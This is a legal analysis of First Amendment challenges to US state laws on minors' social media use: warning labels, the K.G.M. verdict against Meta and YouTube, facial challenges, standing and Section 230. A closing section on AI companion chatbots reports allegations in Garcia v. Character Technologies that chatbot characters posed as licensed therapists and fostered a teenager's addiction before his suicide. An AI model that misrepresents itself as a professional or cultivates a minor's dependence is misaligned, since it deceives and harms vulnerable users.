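Many product labels are exempt from the compelling-interest test under an exception for commercial speech. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), Ohio had disciplined a lawyer over a newspaper advertisement aimed at women injured by a contraceptive device. The advertisement promised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees but didn't mention that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio require that disclosure, reasoning that an advertiser has little constitutional interest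 in withholding accurate information about his service.

Under *Zauderer*, a state may require a company to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about its own goods or services. The requirement must be reasonably related to a sufficient state interest and must not be unjustified or unduly burdensome. The state needs no compelling interest and doesn't have to choose the least restrictive means. If the required statement is commercial but controversial, the requirement must pass the stricter *Central Hudson* test for limits on advertising. If the statement isn't commercial at all, strict scrutiny applies.

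The Supreme Court limited this exception in *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates (NIFLA) v. Becerra* (2018). California required licensed clinics, including ones that opposed abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost family planning services, including abortion. Although the notice was true, the Court refused to apply *Zauderer* because the notice described the state's services instead of the clinics' own and because abortion is controversial. The Court added that it was not questioning health and safety warnings that courts had long accepted.

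The Court also rejected a second notice requirement, for unlicensed centers, as unduly burdensome. A center with a two-word billboard would have had to surround those words with a 29-word government statement, in as many as 13 languages.

A mental health label on a social media app falls somewhere between the clinics' notice and a cigarette warning. Unlike the notice, it concerns the company's own product, but the science behind it is much less settled than the science on smoking.

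### The warning laws of four states

New York, California, Colorado and Minnesota have each passed a warning law for social media, and NetChoice has sued over all four.

| | Required message | When it appears | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York (S4505) | The Surgeon General has warned that excessive use "may be associated with" significant mental health harms | Before the platform provides an addictive feature, and repeatedly | Due to take effect January 1, 2027; NetChoice sued in November 2026 |
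| California (AB 56) | The Surgeon General has warned that social media "is associated with" such harms and "has not been proven safe" for young users | When a minor first logs on, after three hours of use, and hourly after that | Due to start in 2027; NetChoice sued in October 2026 |
| Colorado (HB 24-1136) | The platform's own account of how social media affects young people's brains and health, supported by research | In the version the statute describes, after an hour's use or between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., then every 30 minutes | Blocked in November 2025; on appeal |
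| Minnesota (2025 act) | Text by the state health department on "potential negative mental health impacts" | Each time a user signs in | Due to start July 1, 2026; NetChoice sued in April 2026, and the state moved to dismiss in July |

The New York and California warnings both mention possible benefits for some young users before describing the harms. JURIST's *California governor signs law requiring social media to put health warning labels* gives California's full wording.

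AB 56 also sets the size and duration of the warnings. According to Daily Journal, the first covers a quarter of the screen for at least 10 seconds, though the user can close it. Later warnings cover at least three quarters of the screen for at least 30 seconds, and under the statute (California Legislature, *CA AB56*), the user can't click through them. A 15-year-old who spends four and a half hours on one app would see about 70 seconds of warnings, less than half a percent of her time there.

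That is a light burden if a judge measures it in time. But for 60 of those seconds the warning blocks most of the user's screen, so NetChoice can argue that California interrupts users' speech as well as compelling the company's. NetChoice made a similar argument in its Minnesota complaint, which described the warnings as "designed to block, burden, and browbeat" users (quoted in MPR News, 2026). SAVE, a Minnesota suicide prevention group, supports that state's law.

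In the California suit, NetChoice argues that the state may not force a service to "act as a mouthpiece" for the government (Law360, *NetChoice Seeks To Halt Calif. Social Media Warning Law*). NetChoice sued New York on November 13 (EconoTimes, *NetChoice Challenges New York's Social Media Warning Law Before 2027 Start*, 2026), and in that suit it relies on the injunction in Colorado (Law360, *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law*).

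In *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, Judge Martínez (2025) blocked Colorado's law requiring health warnings for minors eight weeks before it was due to take effect. Each affected consumer would have counted as a separate violation, with a penalty of up to $20,000. Martínez treated protecting minors' health as a compelling interest, but he applied strict scrutiny because he found that the required messages concerned social, political and scientific questions rather than commerce. Colorado had less restrictive options, such as rewarding companies that warned minors voluntarily or warning minors itself.

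Colorado stressed that platforms could choose their own words, but Martínez thought this made no difference because they would still have to speak. The freedom may even have hurt the state, because a company that must explain how social media affects "the developing brain" has to take a position on the research, much as companies would have had to do in the risk reports that the Ninth Circuit rejected in California.

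The suggestion that Colorado warn minors itself is hard to rebut because any government can buy advertising. Colorado's notice could reach a teenager at 1 a.m., when a school poster can't, but the state would need evidence that the timing matters. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, blocked Texas's health warnings on pornography sites partly because the state had not shown that a public information campaign would fail.

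Colorado has appealed to the Tenth Circuit, where it argued in August 2026 that the law requires "factual, research-based information" about companies' own products (MediaPost, *Colorado Battles Tech Group Over Media Warnings*, 2026). A month earlier, the digital rights group Center for Democracy & Technology and others told the court that the required message is "neither factual nor uncontroversial" (MediaPost, *Digital Rights Watchdogs Blast Colorado Warning Label Law*, 2026).

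### Whether a warning at sign-in is commercial speech

Minnesota concedes that its label is content-based but argues that it is commercial speech and therefore qualifies for review under *Zauderer*. The state's *Brief in Support of Defendants' Motion to Dismiss First Amended Complaint* (2026) describes signing in as a transaction in which users give a platform their data and let it show them advertisements in exchange for access. The label appears at sign-in, as a warning on a package does at the point of sale. The brief compares the label with pamphlets on gun safety and suicide prevention that a Maryland county required gun shops to distribute. A federal appeals court treated those pamphlets as commercial speech because they accompanied sales.

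The comparison with ammunition is imperfect, because people use social media platforms to read the news and talk to friends. Minnesota also reads *Moody* as a commercial speech case. That reading is strained, since the Supreme Court compared a platform's main feed with a newspaper. The Court did suggest, however, that *Zauderer* governs rules requiring platforms to explain why they removed a post.

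The Congressional Research Service finds that courts disagree on what has to be commercial. Martínez looked at the required message. The Fifth Circuit looked at the web pages where Texas's warnings would appear, and considered the pages commercial because they sold pornography. In a case about a Florida law, the Eleventh Circuit looked at the state's purpose, which was to inform people who trade their data for access to a platform. Minnesota would probably lose under Martínez's approach and win under the Eleventh Circuit's.

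### Whether a disputed causal claim can be "uncontroversial"

A commercial label still has to be uncontroversial to receive the lighter test. In its amended Minnesota complaint, NetChoice describes the mental health effects of social media as the subject of "intense scholarly and social debate, as well as active litigation", according to MediaPost's *NetChoice Presses Court To Block Minnesota Warning Label Law* (2026). The litigation is a weak objection, because if lawsuits counted, any company could make a warning controversial by suing over it. The scholarly debate is a better objection. The Fifth Circuit found Texas's warnings controversial because experts and studies disagreed about the effects of pornography.

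Judges have no settled definition of an "uncontroversial" health warning. One federal appeals court considers both whether the company is being made to convey a message against its will and the scientific evidence for that message. The evidence is the more useful guide, because a company may not want to give a warning even when the science behind it is strong, as with cigarettes.

On that approach, whether a warning is controversial depends largely on its exact claim. Researchers mostly accept that heavy social media use is associated with depression in some groups of adolescents, as it was in the London and Melbourne studies, but disagree about whether it causes depression. A warning that social media causes depression would almost certainly be controversial. California's "is associated with" is easier to defend, and New York's "may be associated with" is easier still, though it gives readers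 very little information.

But a factual disclosure must also not mislead. A 13-year-old who sees a warning from the Surgeon General will probably conclude that the app can make her ill, not that using it is correlated with illness. NetChoice can argue that the labels are accurate only for readers who know the difference. California's statement that social media "has not been proven safe" is also accurate, but it would be accurate for any untested product.

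New York and California might reply that they are only reporting what an official said. Surgeon General Murthy did issue such a warning, whatever the strength of his evidence. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, drew a similar distinction in a case about a law requiring platforms to disclose their moderation policies. It reasoned that the existence of a company's policies is an uncontroversial fact, even though the policies themselves may be controversial.

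That reply is risky because the Second Circuit was discussing a company's own policies, while the warning labels repeat a government official's opinion. If naming the official were enough to justify the labels, a state could make companies repeat almost anything an official had said. The clinics' notice in *NIFLA* was also literally true, but the Supreme Court still ruled against requiring it.

A state would have a better chance with a fact about the user's own use of the app, such as "You have used this app for three hours today." The statement concerns the company's service, and nobody could reasonably dispute it if the clock is accurate. It would help a teenager who loses track of time. It contains no health advice, but the state could publish that elsewhere.

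### What a plaintiff has to prove in a damages suit

In a damages suit, a person who was hurt asks a court to make the company pay, usually under tort law, the body of state law on civil wrongs. The state doesn't choose a message or a design in advance.

Plaintiffs suing social media companies rely on several overlapping claims. In a design defect claim, the plaintiff argues that the product's design was unreasonably dangerous, often by showing that a safer design was practical. In a negligence claim, the plaintiff must show that the company did not take reasonable care. A company can also be liable for failure to warn if it knew or should have known of a danger and did not tell users about it.

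A girl who loses sleep because videos keep playing might argue that autoplay needed an off switch, that the company released it without checking its effect on children, and that the company never told her parents what it knew. Under each claim, she must also prove that the company's fault contributed to her injury.

### *K.G.M. v. Meta and YouTube*

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury ruled for a 20-year-old woman, identified in court as K.G.M. or Kaley, who said that she had been hooked on social media since childhood and that this had worsened her existing mental health problems. ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) calls the lawsuit the first of its kind. She began using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 9, and told the jury she had been on social media "all day long".

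Her lawyers focused on the platforms' design, blaming recommendation algorithms, infinite scroll, autoplay, likes, and beauty filters that imitate plastic surgery, according to First Things' *Protecting Kids Online Doesn't Threaten Speech or Parental Rights*. This focus helped them avoid a Section 230 defense. TikTok and Snap, also defendants, settled for undisclosed sums before the trial.

The trial lasted five weeks. Addiction scientists testified that social media activates reward pathways in the brain and produces cravings, as drugs do. On March 25 the jury found that Meta and YouTube had been negligent and that each company's negligence was a substantial factor in harming K.G.M. It also found them liable for failing to warn users of the dangers to children. It awarded her $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages, which aim to punish a defendant and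 deter others.

Meta responded that teenagers' mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app". This is a fair objection to blaming Instagram for a national rise in depression, but a weaker answer to K.G.M.'s claim, because a substantial factor doesn't have to be the only cause.

The companies asked the trial judge, Carolyn Kuhl, to set the verdict aside or order a new trial. ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports that she refused in early June, that Meta filed a notice of appeal on July 7, and that YouTube had followed by July 15.

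### New Mexico and the school districts

One day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury ruled for the state against Meta and set a civil penalty of $375 million, more than 60 times K.G.M.'s award. According to ABC News, the jury found that Meta's platforms harm children's mental health and safety. According to Minnesota's brief, it also found that Meta had misled the public about how safe the platforms were. In July, Meta said it would appeal.

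A deception claim avoids some of the First Amendment difficulty because the Constitution does not protect misleading commercial speech. It also changes which evidence matters. For example, Minnesota's brief describes a 2019 Meta study in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. According to the brief, which relies on a Reuters report about court filings, Meta ended the study even though a staff researcher thought it showed a causal effect.

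Like other experiments in which people know they have quit, that study may be weak proof of harm. It is better evidence of what Meta's staff believed while executives were reassuring the public. Mark Zuckerberg, for instance, told a Senate committee in 2024 that most of the scientific evidence did not support a link between social media and mental health.

School districts are among the plaintiffs in the consolidated federal litigation in northern California. A district seeks to recover its own costs, such as pay for extra counselors, so it has to prove that the platforms harmed its students and that this harm cost the district money. The companies can answer that students' distress has many causes and that the district would have needed the extra counselors anyway.

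The K.G.M. verdict doesn't bind the juries in those cases, but it affects how much the companies stand to lose. If each of the roughly 2,400 pending suits produced an award as large as hers, the awards would total about $14.4 billion. That is very unlikely, since some plaintiffs will lose and others will have milder injuries, but even a much smaller expected total could lead companies to settle or redesign their products before an appeals court rules.

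### Why a damages award can raise First Amendment questions

The Supreme Court held in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) that the First Amendment applies to damages awarded to a private person, because a court orders them under state law. An Alabama jury had awarded a city official $500,000 over a civil rights advertisement that contained some errors. The Court overturned the award, reasoning that the fear of such verdicts can silence speakers as effectively as a criminal law can.

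The same reasoning can apply to product design. If juries hold companies liable for sending too many notifications, the companies will send fewer, just as they would under a statute. That is why the federal court handling the consolidated suits dismissed the claims about notifications.

Failure-to-warn claims raise a harder problem because a jury has made Meta pay partly for not warning users, while a judge has held that Colorado probably can't order Meta to warn them. The two results may be consistent because a jury can hold a company liable only after a plaintiff proves the company's fault and her own injury. Justice Gorsuch drew a similar distinction in *Chiles* between malpractice suits and Colorado's ban on conversion therapy. A company facing tort liability can also choose its own warning or remove the dangerous feature.

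Martínez gave no weight to a company's freedom to choose its own words. If an appeals court agrees that warnings about social media are not commercial speech, Meta and YouTube could argue that a duty to warn in tort law must also pass strict scrutiny. Much of ordinary product law might then be hard to apply to online services, so a court may prefer to limit Martínez's reasoning to messages that a legislature requires in advance.

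### Whether the jury blamed design or content

The columnist David French rejected the comparison between social media and a drug. In a passage quoted in First Things, he wrote that a platform delivers speech, some of it harmful and some inspiring, but "it's all speech." Clare Morell, who has defended parental-consent laws, answers in First Things that the case "was about addictive design, not speech" and that companies could change their designs without altering any posts.

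French's point has some force, because an endless feed of dull content would not hold a child's attention. Content is therefore necessary for the harm, but it need not be the only cause. If a child watches the same cartoons for one hour without autoplay and for three hours with it, the design caused the extra two hours.

Morell's distinction works for autoplay and infinite scroll but less well for the other features in the case. Likes are messages from other people, a recommendation algorithm affects which posts a user sees, and a beauty filter helps users make pictures of themselves, which they may then post. At the trial, the defendants repeatedly objected that questions were straying into content.

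The internal Meta surveys that Minnesota cites also show how hard it can be to separate the effects of an algorithm from those of the content it delivers. In one survey, 8.4% of Instagram users aged 13 to 15 reported seeing self-harm content in the past week, compared with 6.7% of all users. An algorithm may have delivered those posts, but a jury that blamed it would be doing so largely because of what the posts contained.

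An appeals court could therefore accept the claim about infinite scroll and reject the one about likes, but it would then have to decide whether the award can stand, since the jury heard evidence about both. Morell goes too far when she writes that the verdict and the growing number of state laws on minors' access can survive constitutional review. The jury decided whether two companies had harmed one woman, and it had no power to decide whether a state may keep other teenagers off their platforms.

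Nico Perrino of FIRE raised a different objection to the verdict, asking "Where were the parents?" Morell replied that the companies present their platforms as safe for children and that a child can open an account without a parent's consent. Her reply is especially relevant to failure-to-warn claims, because parents can't protect a child from a danger the company knows about but they don't.

### Restrictions, warnings and damages compared

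| | Restriction | Warning | Damages suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must be proved | Under strict scrutiny, a compelling interest and no less restrictive means; under intermediate scrutiny, an important interest and a reasonably close fit | Under *Zauderer*, that the message is factual, uncontroversial and not unduly burdensome; otherwise a stricter test applies | That the company was at fault and that this contributed to the plaintiff's injury |
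| Who decides | Legislators, then judges | Legislators or a health agency, then judges | A jury, then judges on appeal |
| When protection arrives | When the law takes effect, unless a court blocks it | When the label appears, if users act on it | After the injury; for other users, when the company changes its product |

K.G.M. did not win damages until about 14 years after she started using YouTube. A restriction or warning can protect children before they are hurt, but only if it survives in court, and Colorado's warning never took effect.

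Restrictions and damages suits also require different kinds of proof. A state defending a restriction under strict scrutiny has to show that a product harms children in general, and the average effects in large studies are small. A plaintiff can instead use her own history of use, her medical records and the company's files. Because her case concerns her own injuries, the verdict is little evidence of harm to anyone else. Minnesota cites both of the March verdicts in defense of its label, but the K.G.M. verdict shows only that a jury blamed two companies for one woman's injuries.

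Supporters of warnings have some evidence from tobacco labels. A California Legislature analysis of AB 56 quotes Murthy's statement that tobacco studies show labels can raise awareness and change behavior. A smoker usually sees the label while deciding whether to smoke, and Minnesota's label appears at a comparable moment. But California's hourly warnings reach teenagers who have already used an app for three hours. Some of them may already know they should stop but feel unable to, and a warning doesn't make stopping easier.

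Companies would find a statute easier to follow than a series of verdicts. A law banning autoplay for minors specifies what a company must change, while one jury might blame a feature that an earlier jury accepted. But plaintiffs can use lawsuits to force companies to hand over internal research, which legislators seldom see. A state that wants to ban autoplay could use that research to show that the feature keeps children watching longer than they intend, and could then write a narrower law than the ones courts have blocked.

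## How the form of a lawsuit can decide the outcome

Georgia, Mississippi and Texas have each won court orders that let them enforce laws on minors' use of apps. None of those orders rests on a finding that the law meets the compelling-interest test. Georgia won because the challenger had not submitted enough evidence, Mississippi won through brief emergency orders, and Texas won because judges expected a lighter test to apply.

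### Challenging a whole law or one application

A company can challenge a law as applied, asking a court to stop the state from enforcing it against that company or against particular speech. It can also bring a facial challenge, which asks the court to strike down the whole law. Outside free speech cases, the Congressional Research Service explains, a facial challenger usually has to show that the law is invalid in every application. The First Amendment allows an easier claim, called overbreadth, which requires showing that a substantial number of the law's applications are unconstitutional relative to its legitimate ones. Courts allow this because a broad law can scare people out of speaking, and those people seldom sue.

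Trade groups like facial challenges because one victory can stop a law before it takes effect. But in *Moody*, the Supreme Court warned that a judge hearing such a challenge has to work out everything the law covers, decide which applications violate the First Amendment, and weigh those against the rest. The Court could not do this for the Florida and Texas laws because the parties had argued mainly about the best-known feeds. It did not know how the laws affected other services, such as private messages, where a platform may not be expressing anything.

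To see how the weighing works, suppose a state law covers 60 services and requires a parent's consent before anyone under 16 uses any of four features. Each feature on each service counts as one application.

| | Personalized feeds | Public comments | In-app purchases | Location sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 social networks | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 20 games | 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 30 shopping apps | 0 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
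| Total | 10 | 30 | 60 | 60 |

Suppose the judge decides that the state may require consent for purchases and location sharing but not for feeds and comments. Then 40 of the 160 applications are unconstitutional and 120 are lawful, so a facial challenge to the whole law would probably fail. If the challenger had submitted evidence only about feeds and comments on the ten social networks, the judge would have seen just 20 applications, all of them unconstitutional. The whole law would then have looked unconstitutional, and the judge would have repeated the mistake that the Supreme Court corrected in *Moody*.

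The challenger would do better to attack the rules on feeds and comments separately, since every application of those two rules is unconstitutional. In a similar case over Texas's SCOPE Act, a law on minors' use of social media, the trial judge refused to block the whole act because the challengers had not shown that enough of its applications were unconstitutional (Douglas, 2026, *Computer & Communications Industry Association v. Paxton*). He did block its requirement to filter harmful content. The outcome can therefore depend on whether a legislature writes one combined rule or several separate ones.

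Counting applications also gives each one equal weight. Children might spend 90 million hours a month on the feeds and comments in this example and 10 million on everything else. *Moody* provides no formula for choosing between counting features and counting hours, so a challenger has good reason to submit both counts.

One social network suing only for itself would need evidence about just four applications of the law. It would probably win on two of them, but the other 59 services would still have to comply.

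### Georgia's SB 351

Georgia's law, passed in 2024, requires platforms to make "commercially reasonable" efforts to verify users' ages and to get a parent's consent before a child under 16 opens an account. It also limits the personal data platforms may use to advertise to those children. NetChoice sued in May 2025. In June, days before the law was due to take effect, Judge Amy Totenberg blocked the parts NetChoice had challenged. Fortune (2025) reports her view that the law restricts minors' rights and discourages anonymous speech.

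*11th Circ. Torn On Ga.'s Social Media Restrictions For Children* (Riggall, 2026) reports that at the appeal hearing in March 2026, the Eleventh Circuit judges suggested that some provisions were "clearly constitutional" and that others would probably fail. *Moody* requires courts to weigh the two against each other in such a case. On October 15, the three judges unanimously lifted the block because NetChoice had not given them the facts or arguments they needed for that weighing.

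Judge Kevin Newsom, who wrote the opinion, noted that NetChoice had named eight members, including Meta, Reddit and Dreamwidth, along with newer ones such as Tumblr. It had not provided a full list of its members that the law covers, and it had not identified any covered site that hosts unprotected speech, where the law might be valid. "We've learned the facial-challenge lesson the hard way," Newsom wrote, in a passage quoted by Reason. In *Moody*, the Supreme Court had faulted the Eleventh Circuit for looking only at the obvious applications.

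NetChoice could reasonably object that SB 351 is simpler than the laws in *Moody*. On every covered site, a child needs consent to open an account and adults have to prove their age, so a judge might be able to decide whether this main rule is constitutional without a list of sites. But the objection does not apply to the limits on advertising data, which restrict a company's use of information about a child and leave her free to read and post. A court asked to strike down both rules together still has to weigh one against the other.

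Judge Totenberg had also found the phrase "commercially reasonable" too vague. The appeals court rejected that ground because she had raised it herself and NetChoice had never argued it. The court therefore did not decide whether the phrase is clear enough.

Georgia's victory is narrower than the one Florida won from the same court a day earlier. In the Florida case the judges found that the law was probably content-neutral and did not burden too much speech. In the Georgia case they found only that NetChoice had not proved its claim, so a state that copies SB 351 can't say that the court approved its rules on access.

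The case now returns to Totenberg, where NetChoice could submit a fuller record or its members could bring as-applied claims, perhaps with evidence of their compliance costs. *Georgia can limit minors' social media accounts, judges say* (Manins, 2026) reports that the state's attorney general, Chris Carr, expected these costs to be minor because NetChoice's members already have much of the technology. NetChoice replied that some members could not afford to comply. In an as-applied claim, a small site could try to prove its own costs without accounting for YouTube's.

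Other challengers have had the same difficulty. In March 2026 the Ninth Circuit lifted the block on California's requirement that platforms estimate children's ages, because the record did not show that the requirement was invalid on its face, according to Bloomberg Government's *NetChoice’s California Internet Law Win is Partly Reversed* (2026). One of the two judges who ruled for Ohio also relied on the lack of a record.

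### Who may sue on behalf of young users

To have standing, a challenger must show that the law injures or will soon injure it and that a court order would help. A platform that could be fined has standing to defend its own rights, and a trade group may sue for its members. It is less clear whether the group may also rely on the rights of teenagers who use the platforms. This can matter a great deal if a judge finds that a feed is not the company's own expression, because teenagers clearly still have a right to read what is in it.

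In *Virginia v. American Booksellers Association* (1988), the Supreme Court let booksellers rely on their customers' rights to challenge a law restricting the display of sexual material where minors could see it. As Douglas explains, the booksellers themselves had to choose between costly compliance and the risk of prosecution. They also shared their customers' interest in having the books on display.

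Platforms and teenagers have similar interests when a law stops a 14-year-old from opening an account. Their interests may conflict when a law removes a feature that keeps her online longer than she intends, because the company earns money from the extra time. The conflict is greater when a trade group opposes limits on using children's data for advertising.

In *Elk Grove Unified School District v. Newdow* (2004), the Supreme Court denied a father standing to challenge the recitation of the Pledge of Allegiance at his daughter's school, partly because their interests might conflict. Judges could apply the same reasoning separately to each provision of a social media law, letting a trade group assert minors' rights against an account ban but not against a limit on data. In the Ohio case, two of the three judges did not let NetChoice assert minors' rights at all.

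Teenagers can also sue for themselves, but a challenge to the SCOPE Act shows how difficult that can be. The plaintiffs included a student group, a 16-year-old known as M.F. and an adult, Brandon Closson, who posts about living with bipolar disorder. M.F. feared that platforms would hide songs that mention suicide, and Closson was afraid of losing a humorous video of a gorilla drinking beer, which he had posted as a warning about his own experience with alcohol.

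In July 2026 a Fifth Circuit panel held that the plaintiffs lacked standing to challenge the filtering requirement. The requirement applies to platforms and not to the plaintiffs, so they had to show a substantial risk that a platform would suppress their speech because of the law. Their best evidence was a YouTube executive's statement that the company "may need" to remove too much. The panel held that this did not show what YouTube would probably do.

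On October 28, the Fifth Circuit vacated its July opinion so that all its active judges could rehear *Computer & Communications Industry Association v. Paxton* (2026). If they adopt the July opinion's view of standing, and other judges refuse to let trade groups assert minors' rights, there may be no one who can raise those rights until platforms have started removing posts.

The problem should be smaller for account limits like Georgia's, because it is clear how a platform will treat a child who lacks parental consent. But minors generally must sue through an adult, as M.F. did, and a 15-year-old whose parents refuse consent may have trouble finding an adult willing to sue for her.

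### Emergency orders in Mississippi and Texas

When a trial judge blocks a law, the state can ask an appeals court for a stay, which suspends the block during the appeal. The appeals court considers whether the state has made a strong showing that it will win, whether the state will suffer irreparable harm without a stay, whether a stay would injure others, and where the public interest lies.

Mississippi's HB 1126 requires social media sites to verify users' ages, get a parent's consent for minors' accounts and try to protect minors from harmful material. The legislature passed it in 2024, after a teenager died by suicide following sexual extortion on Instagram. Howe's *Supreme Court allows restrictions on children’s access to social media* reports that Judge Halil Suleyman Ozerden accepted that the state may have a compelling interest but blocked the law for several NetChoice members, because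 parents already had many tools for supervising their children. The Fifth Circuit suspended his order in July 2025.

NetChoice asked the Supreme Court to restore the block on the law. It objected that the law would take effect before "even one judge" had explained why it was constitutional. Mississippi answered that the law had applied to other sites for more than a year and that NetChoice had not identified anyone with a complaint about access. The justices refused in August without giving reasons.

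Only Justice Brett Kavanaugh explained his vote. He thought the law was likely unconstitutional, but he agreed to leave it in force because NetChoice had not shown that the harm to its members outweighed the benefits to the state. This reasoning is hard to apply elsewhere, because each side can claim irreparable harm almost automatically. Courts have long held that even a brief loss of First Amendment freedoms is irreparable harm, and the Fifth Circuit holds that a state necessarily suffers irreparable harm when a court blocks its law.

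Texas's App Store Accountability Act, which covers far more than social media, requires app stores to verify users' ages and get a parent's consent before a minor downloads an app or makes an in-app purchase. A trial judge applied strict scrutiny and blocked the law in December 2025. The Fifth Circuit suspended that block in June 2026, in *Students Engaged in Advancing Texas v. Paxton* (2026). The panel reasoned that an app listing proposes a commercial transaction even if the app is free, because users provide their data in exchange. It therefore expected intermediate scrutiny at most, and thought the law would probably pass. It called the state's interest in protecting children "substantial, if not compelling", a difference that did not matter under intermediate scrutiny.

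The challengers argued that the law limits access to news and educational material, according to the Associated Press' *Supreme Court won't block Texas from enforcing law requiring age verification* (2026). *Brown* gives them some support, because selling a video game is also a commercial transaction, yet the Supreme Court applied strict scrutiny. Texas can answer that California singled out violent games, while the Texas consent rule applies to almost every app. *Brown* is a good reason not to treat the apps themselves as commercial speech, but it does not show that the Texas law is content-based.

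On July 6, 2026, the Supreme Court left the Texas law in force with one-sentence orders in the trade group's and the students' cases. The justices did not say whether they agreed with the panel about commercial speech or thought, as Kavanaugh had in the Mississippi case, that the challengers had not shown enough harm. The Washington Legal Foundation objects on its *Computer & Communications Industry Ass’n v. Paxton* (2026) page that the law takes effect "without full appellate review".

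The Fifth Circuit panel also thought the trial judge was wrong to block enforcement against everyone. It relied on *Trump v. CASA* (2025), in which the Supreme Court restricted such universal injunctions. In its view, any order should protect only the plaintiffs and the trade group's identified members. Together with *Moody*, this limit makes early facial challenges much less attractive. In the invented example, a trade group would need evidence about all 60 services to get a preliminary injunction that protects only its ten members.

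### Section 230 and Texas's filtering requirement

A state can't enforce a law that conflicts with a federal statute, even if it proves a compelling interest. Section 230, for example, prohibits treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. Judges normally decide such statutory questions before constitutional ones, so a state can lose before a judge considers its interest in protecting children.

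The SCOPE Act requires platforms to adopt a strategy for keeping known minors from seeing content that promotes, glorifies or facilitates self-harm, eating disorders, substance abuse, bullying and several other harms. The trial judge held that this requirement failed strict scrutiny, was too vague and conflicted with Section 230. The Fifth Circuit panel relied only on Section 230 in its July opinion, which the full court later vacated.

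Judge Dana Douglas asked what the law would make a platform do. In her view, Section 230 bars a duty that a platform can meet only by monitoring, altering or removing other people's posts. Texas argued that it would be punishing platforms for breaking the statute, whether or not any post had caused harm. Douglas replied that this reasoning would let states turn any damages claim barred by Section 230 into a statutory duty. She distinguished age checks from such duties, quoting an earlier Fifth Circuit decision: "publishers do not filter audiences; they filter content."

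Judge James Ho dissented on this point, arguing that under *Moody* a platform engages in its own speech when it selects and arranges posts, and that Section 230 covers only liability for other people's speech. In 2024, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware had reasoned similarly about TikTok's recommendations. Douglas answered that the First Amendment and Section 230 can both protect the same editorial decision.

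Ho fairly complains that platforms describe a feed as their own speech when they oppose regulation and as other people's speech when someone sues them. But the states' arguments conflict too. California persuaded a judge that personalized feeds had not been shown to be the companies' speech, while Ho's argument for Texas depends on treating a platform's selection of posts as the platform's own speech. His argument also fits recommendations better than it fits the Texas requirement, which makes platforms block posts altogether.

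The full Fifth Circuit has not set a date for argument, and its October order leaves in place the trial judge's block on the filtering requirement. If Texas wins on Section 230, it will still have to defend the requirement under the First Amendment.

Section 230 is less of an obstacle when a state regulates a platform's own use of data. In the Georgia case, the Eleventh Circuit rejected NetChoice's Section 230 objection to the advertising limits because the limits restrict how platforms target children and do not make platforms liable for anything a user posted.

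## A worked example: limits on AI companion chatbots for minors

AI companions are chatbots that simulate a friend, a romantic partner or a therapist. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 bills on chatbots in 37 states. Few judges have reviewed such laws, so legislators have to predict how courts will apply tests they developed for magazines, cable channels and social media.

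The prediction depends on which rule a state adopts. A state could ban AI companions for everyone under 18. It could let minors use them but require the company to disclose that the user is talking to a machine and to respond to signs of suicidal thinking. Or it could ban only designs that discourage a minor from ending a conversation. Existing laws and bills contain versions of all three.

| | Main rules for minors | Status |
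|---|---|---|
| GUARD Act (U.S. Senate, S. 3062) | No access to AI companions under 18; age verification | Introduced in 2025; still a bill |
| California SB 243 | Disclosure that the chatbot is not human, break reminders, a protocol for suicidal users of any age | Signed October 2025; in force since January 2026 |
| Washington, chapter 168 of 2026 | No manipulative engagement features | Enacted March 2026 |
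| New York S. 9051-B | None of twelve "unsafe" features | Signed October 28, 2026; takes effect January 1, 2027 |

Congress has not settled on an approach. The House passed a package of child safety bills in late June 2026, but PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) reports that the Senate has different versions of some of those bills. In August a Senate committee advanced four bills, including measures on chatbots, and several senators called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

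### Whether chatbot output is protected speech

If chatbot output had no First Amendment protection, all three rules would be much easier to defend. The best-known ruling on the question is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, began using Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, in April 2023. He talked mostly to one based on a queen from *Game of Thrones*. He died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued, alleging that he had become addicted to the app, withdrawn from his family and quit his basketball team, and that some characters had posed as licensed therapists.

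Character.AI asked the court to dismiss the suit on First Amendment grounds. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused and let most of the claims proceed. *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment* (Thayer, 2026) quotes her as "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech". In her view, the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model are expression. But she let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech and allowed the product liability claims only insofar as they concerned the app's design and not the ideas in its conversations.

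The case had settled by March 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling and no jury decided what caused the boy's death. Bernstein (2026) writes in *From Bans to Recalls* that courts have so far declined to treat companion output as protected speech. Conway did decline to do so, but she also declined to hold that the output is unprotected. A free-speech lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* (2025) called the result a "punt".

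Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, makes the case for protection on behalf of TechFreedom, a technology policy think tank. He argues that a company edits its chatbot, much as a newspaper edits its pages, by choosing the training data, setting goals for the model's behavior and deciding what it will refuse to do. The comparison works well for refusals, because a company that trains its model never to praise terrorism has taken a position, as a platform does when it removes such posts. It works less well for an individual reply to a teenager, which nobody at the company wrote or read. Justice Barrett raised a similar doubt in her *Moody* concurrence, on which Conway relied.

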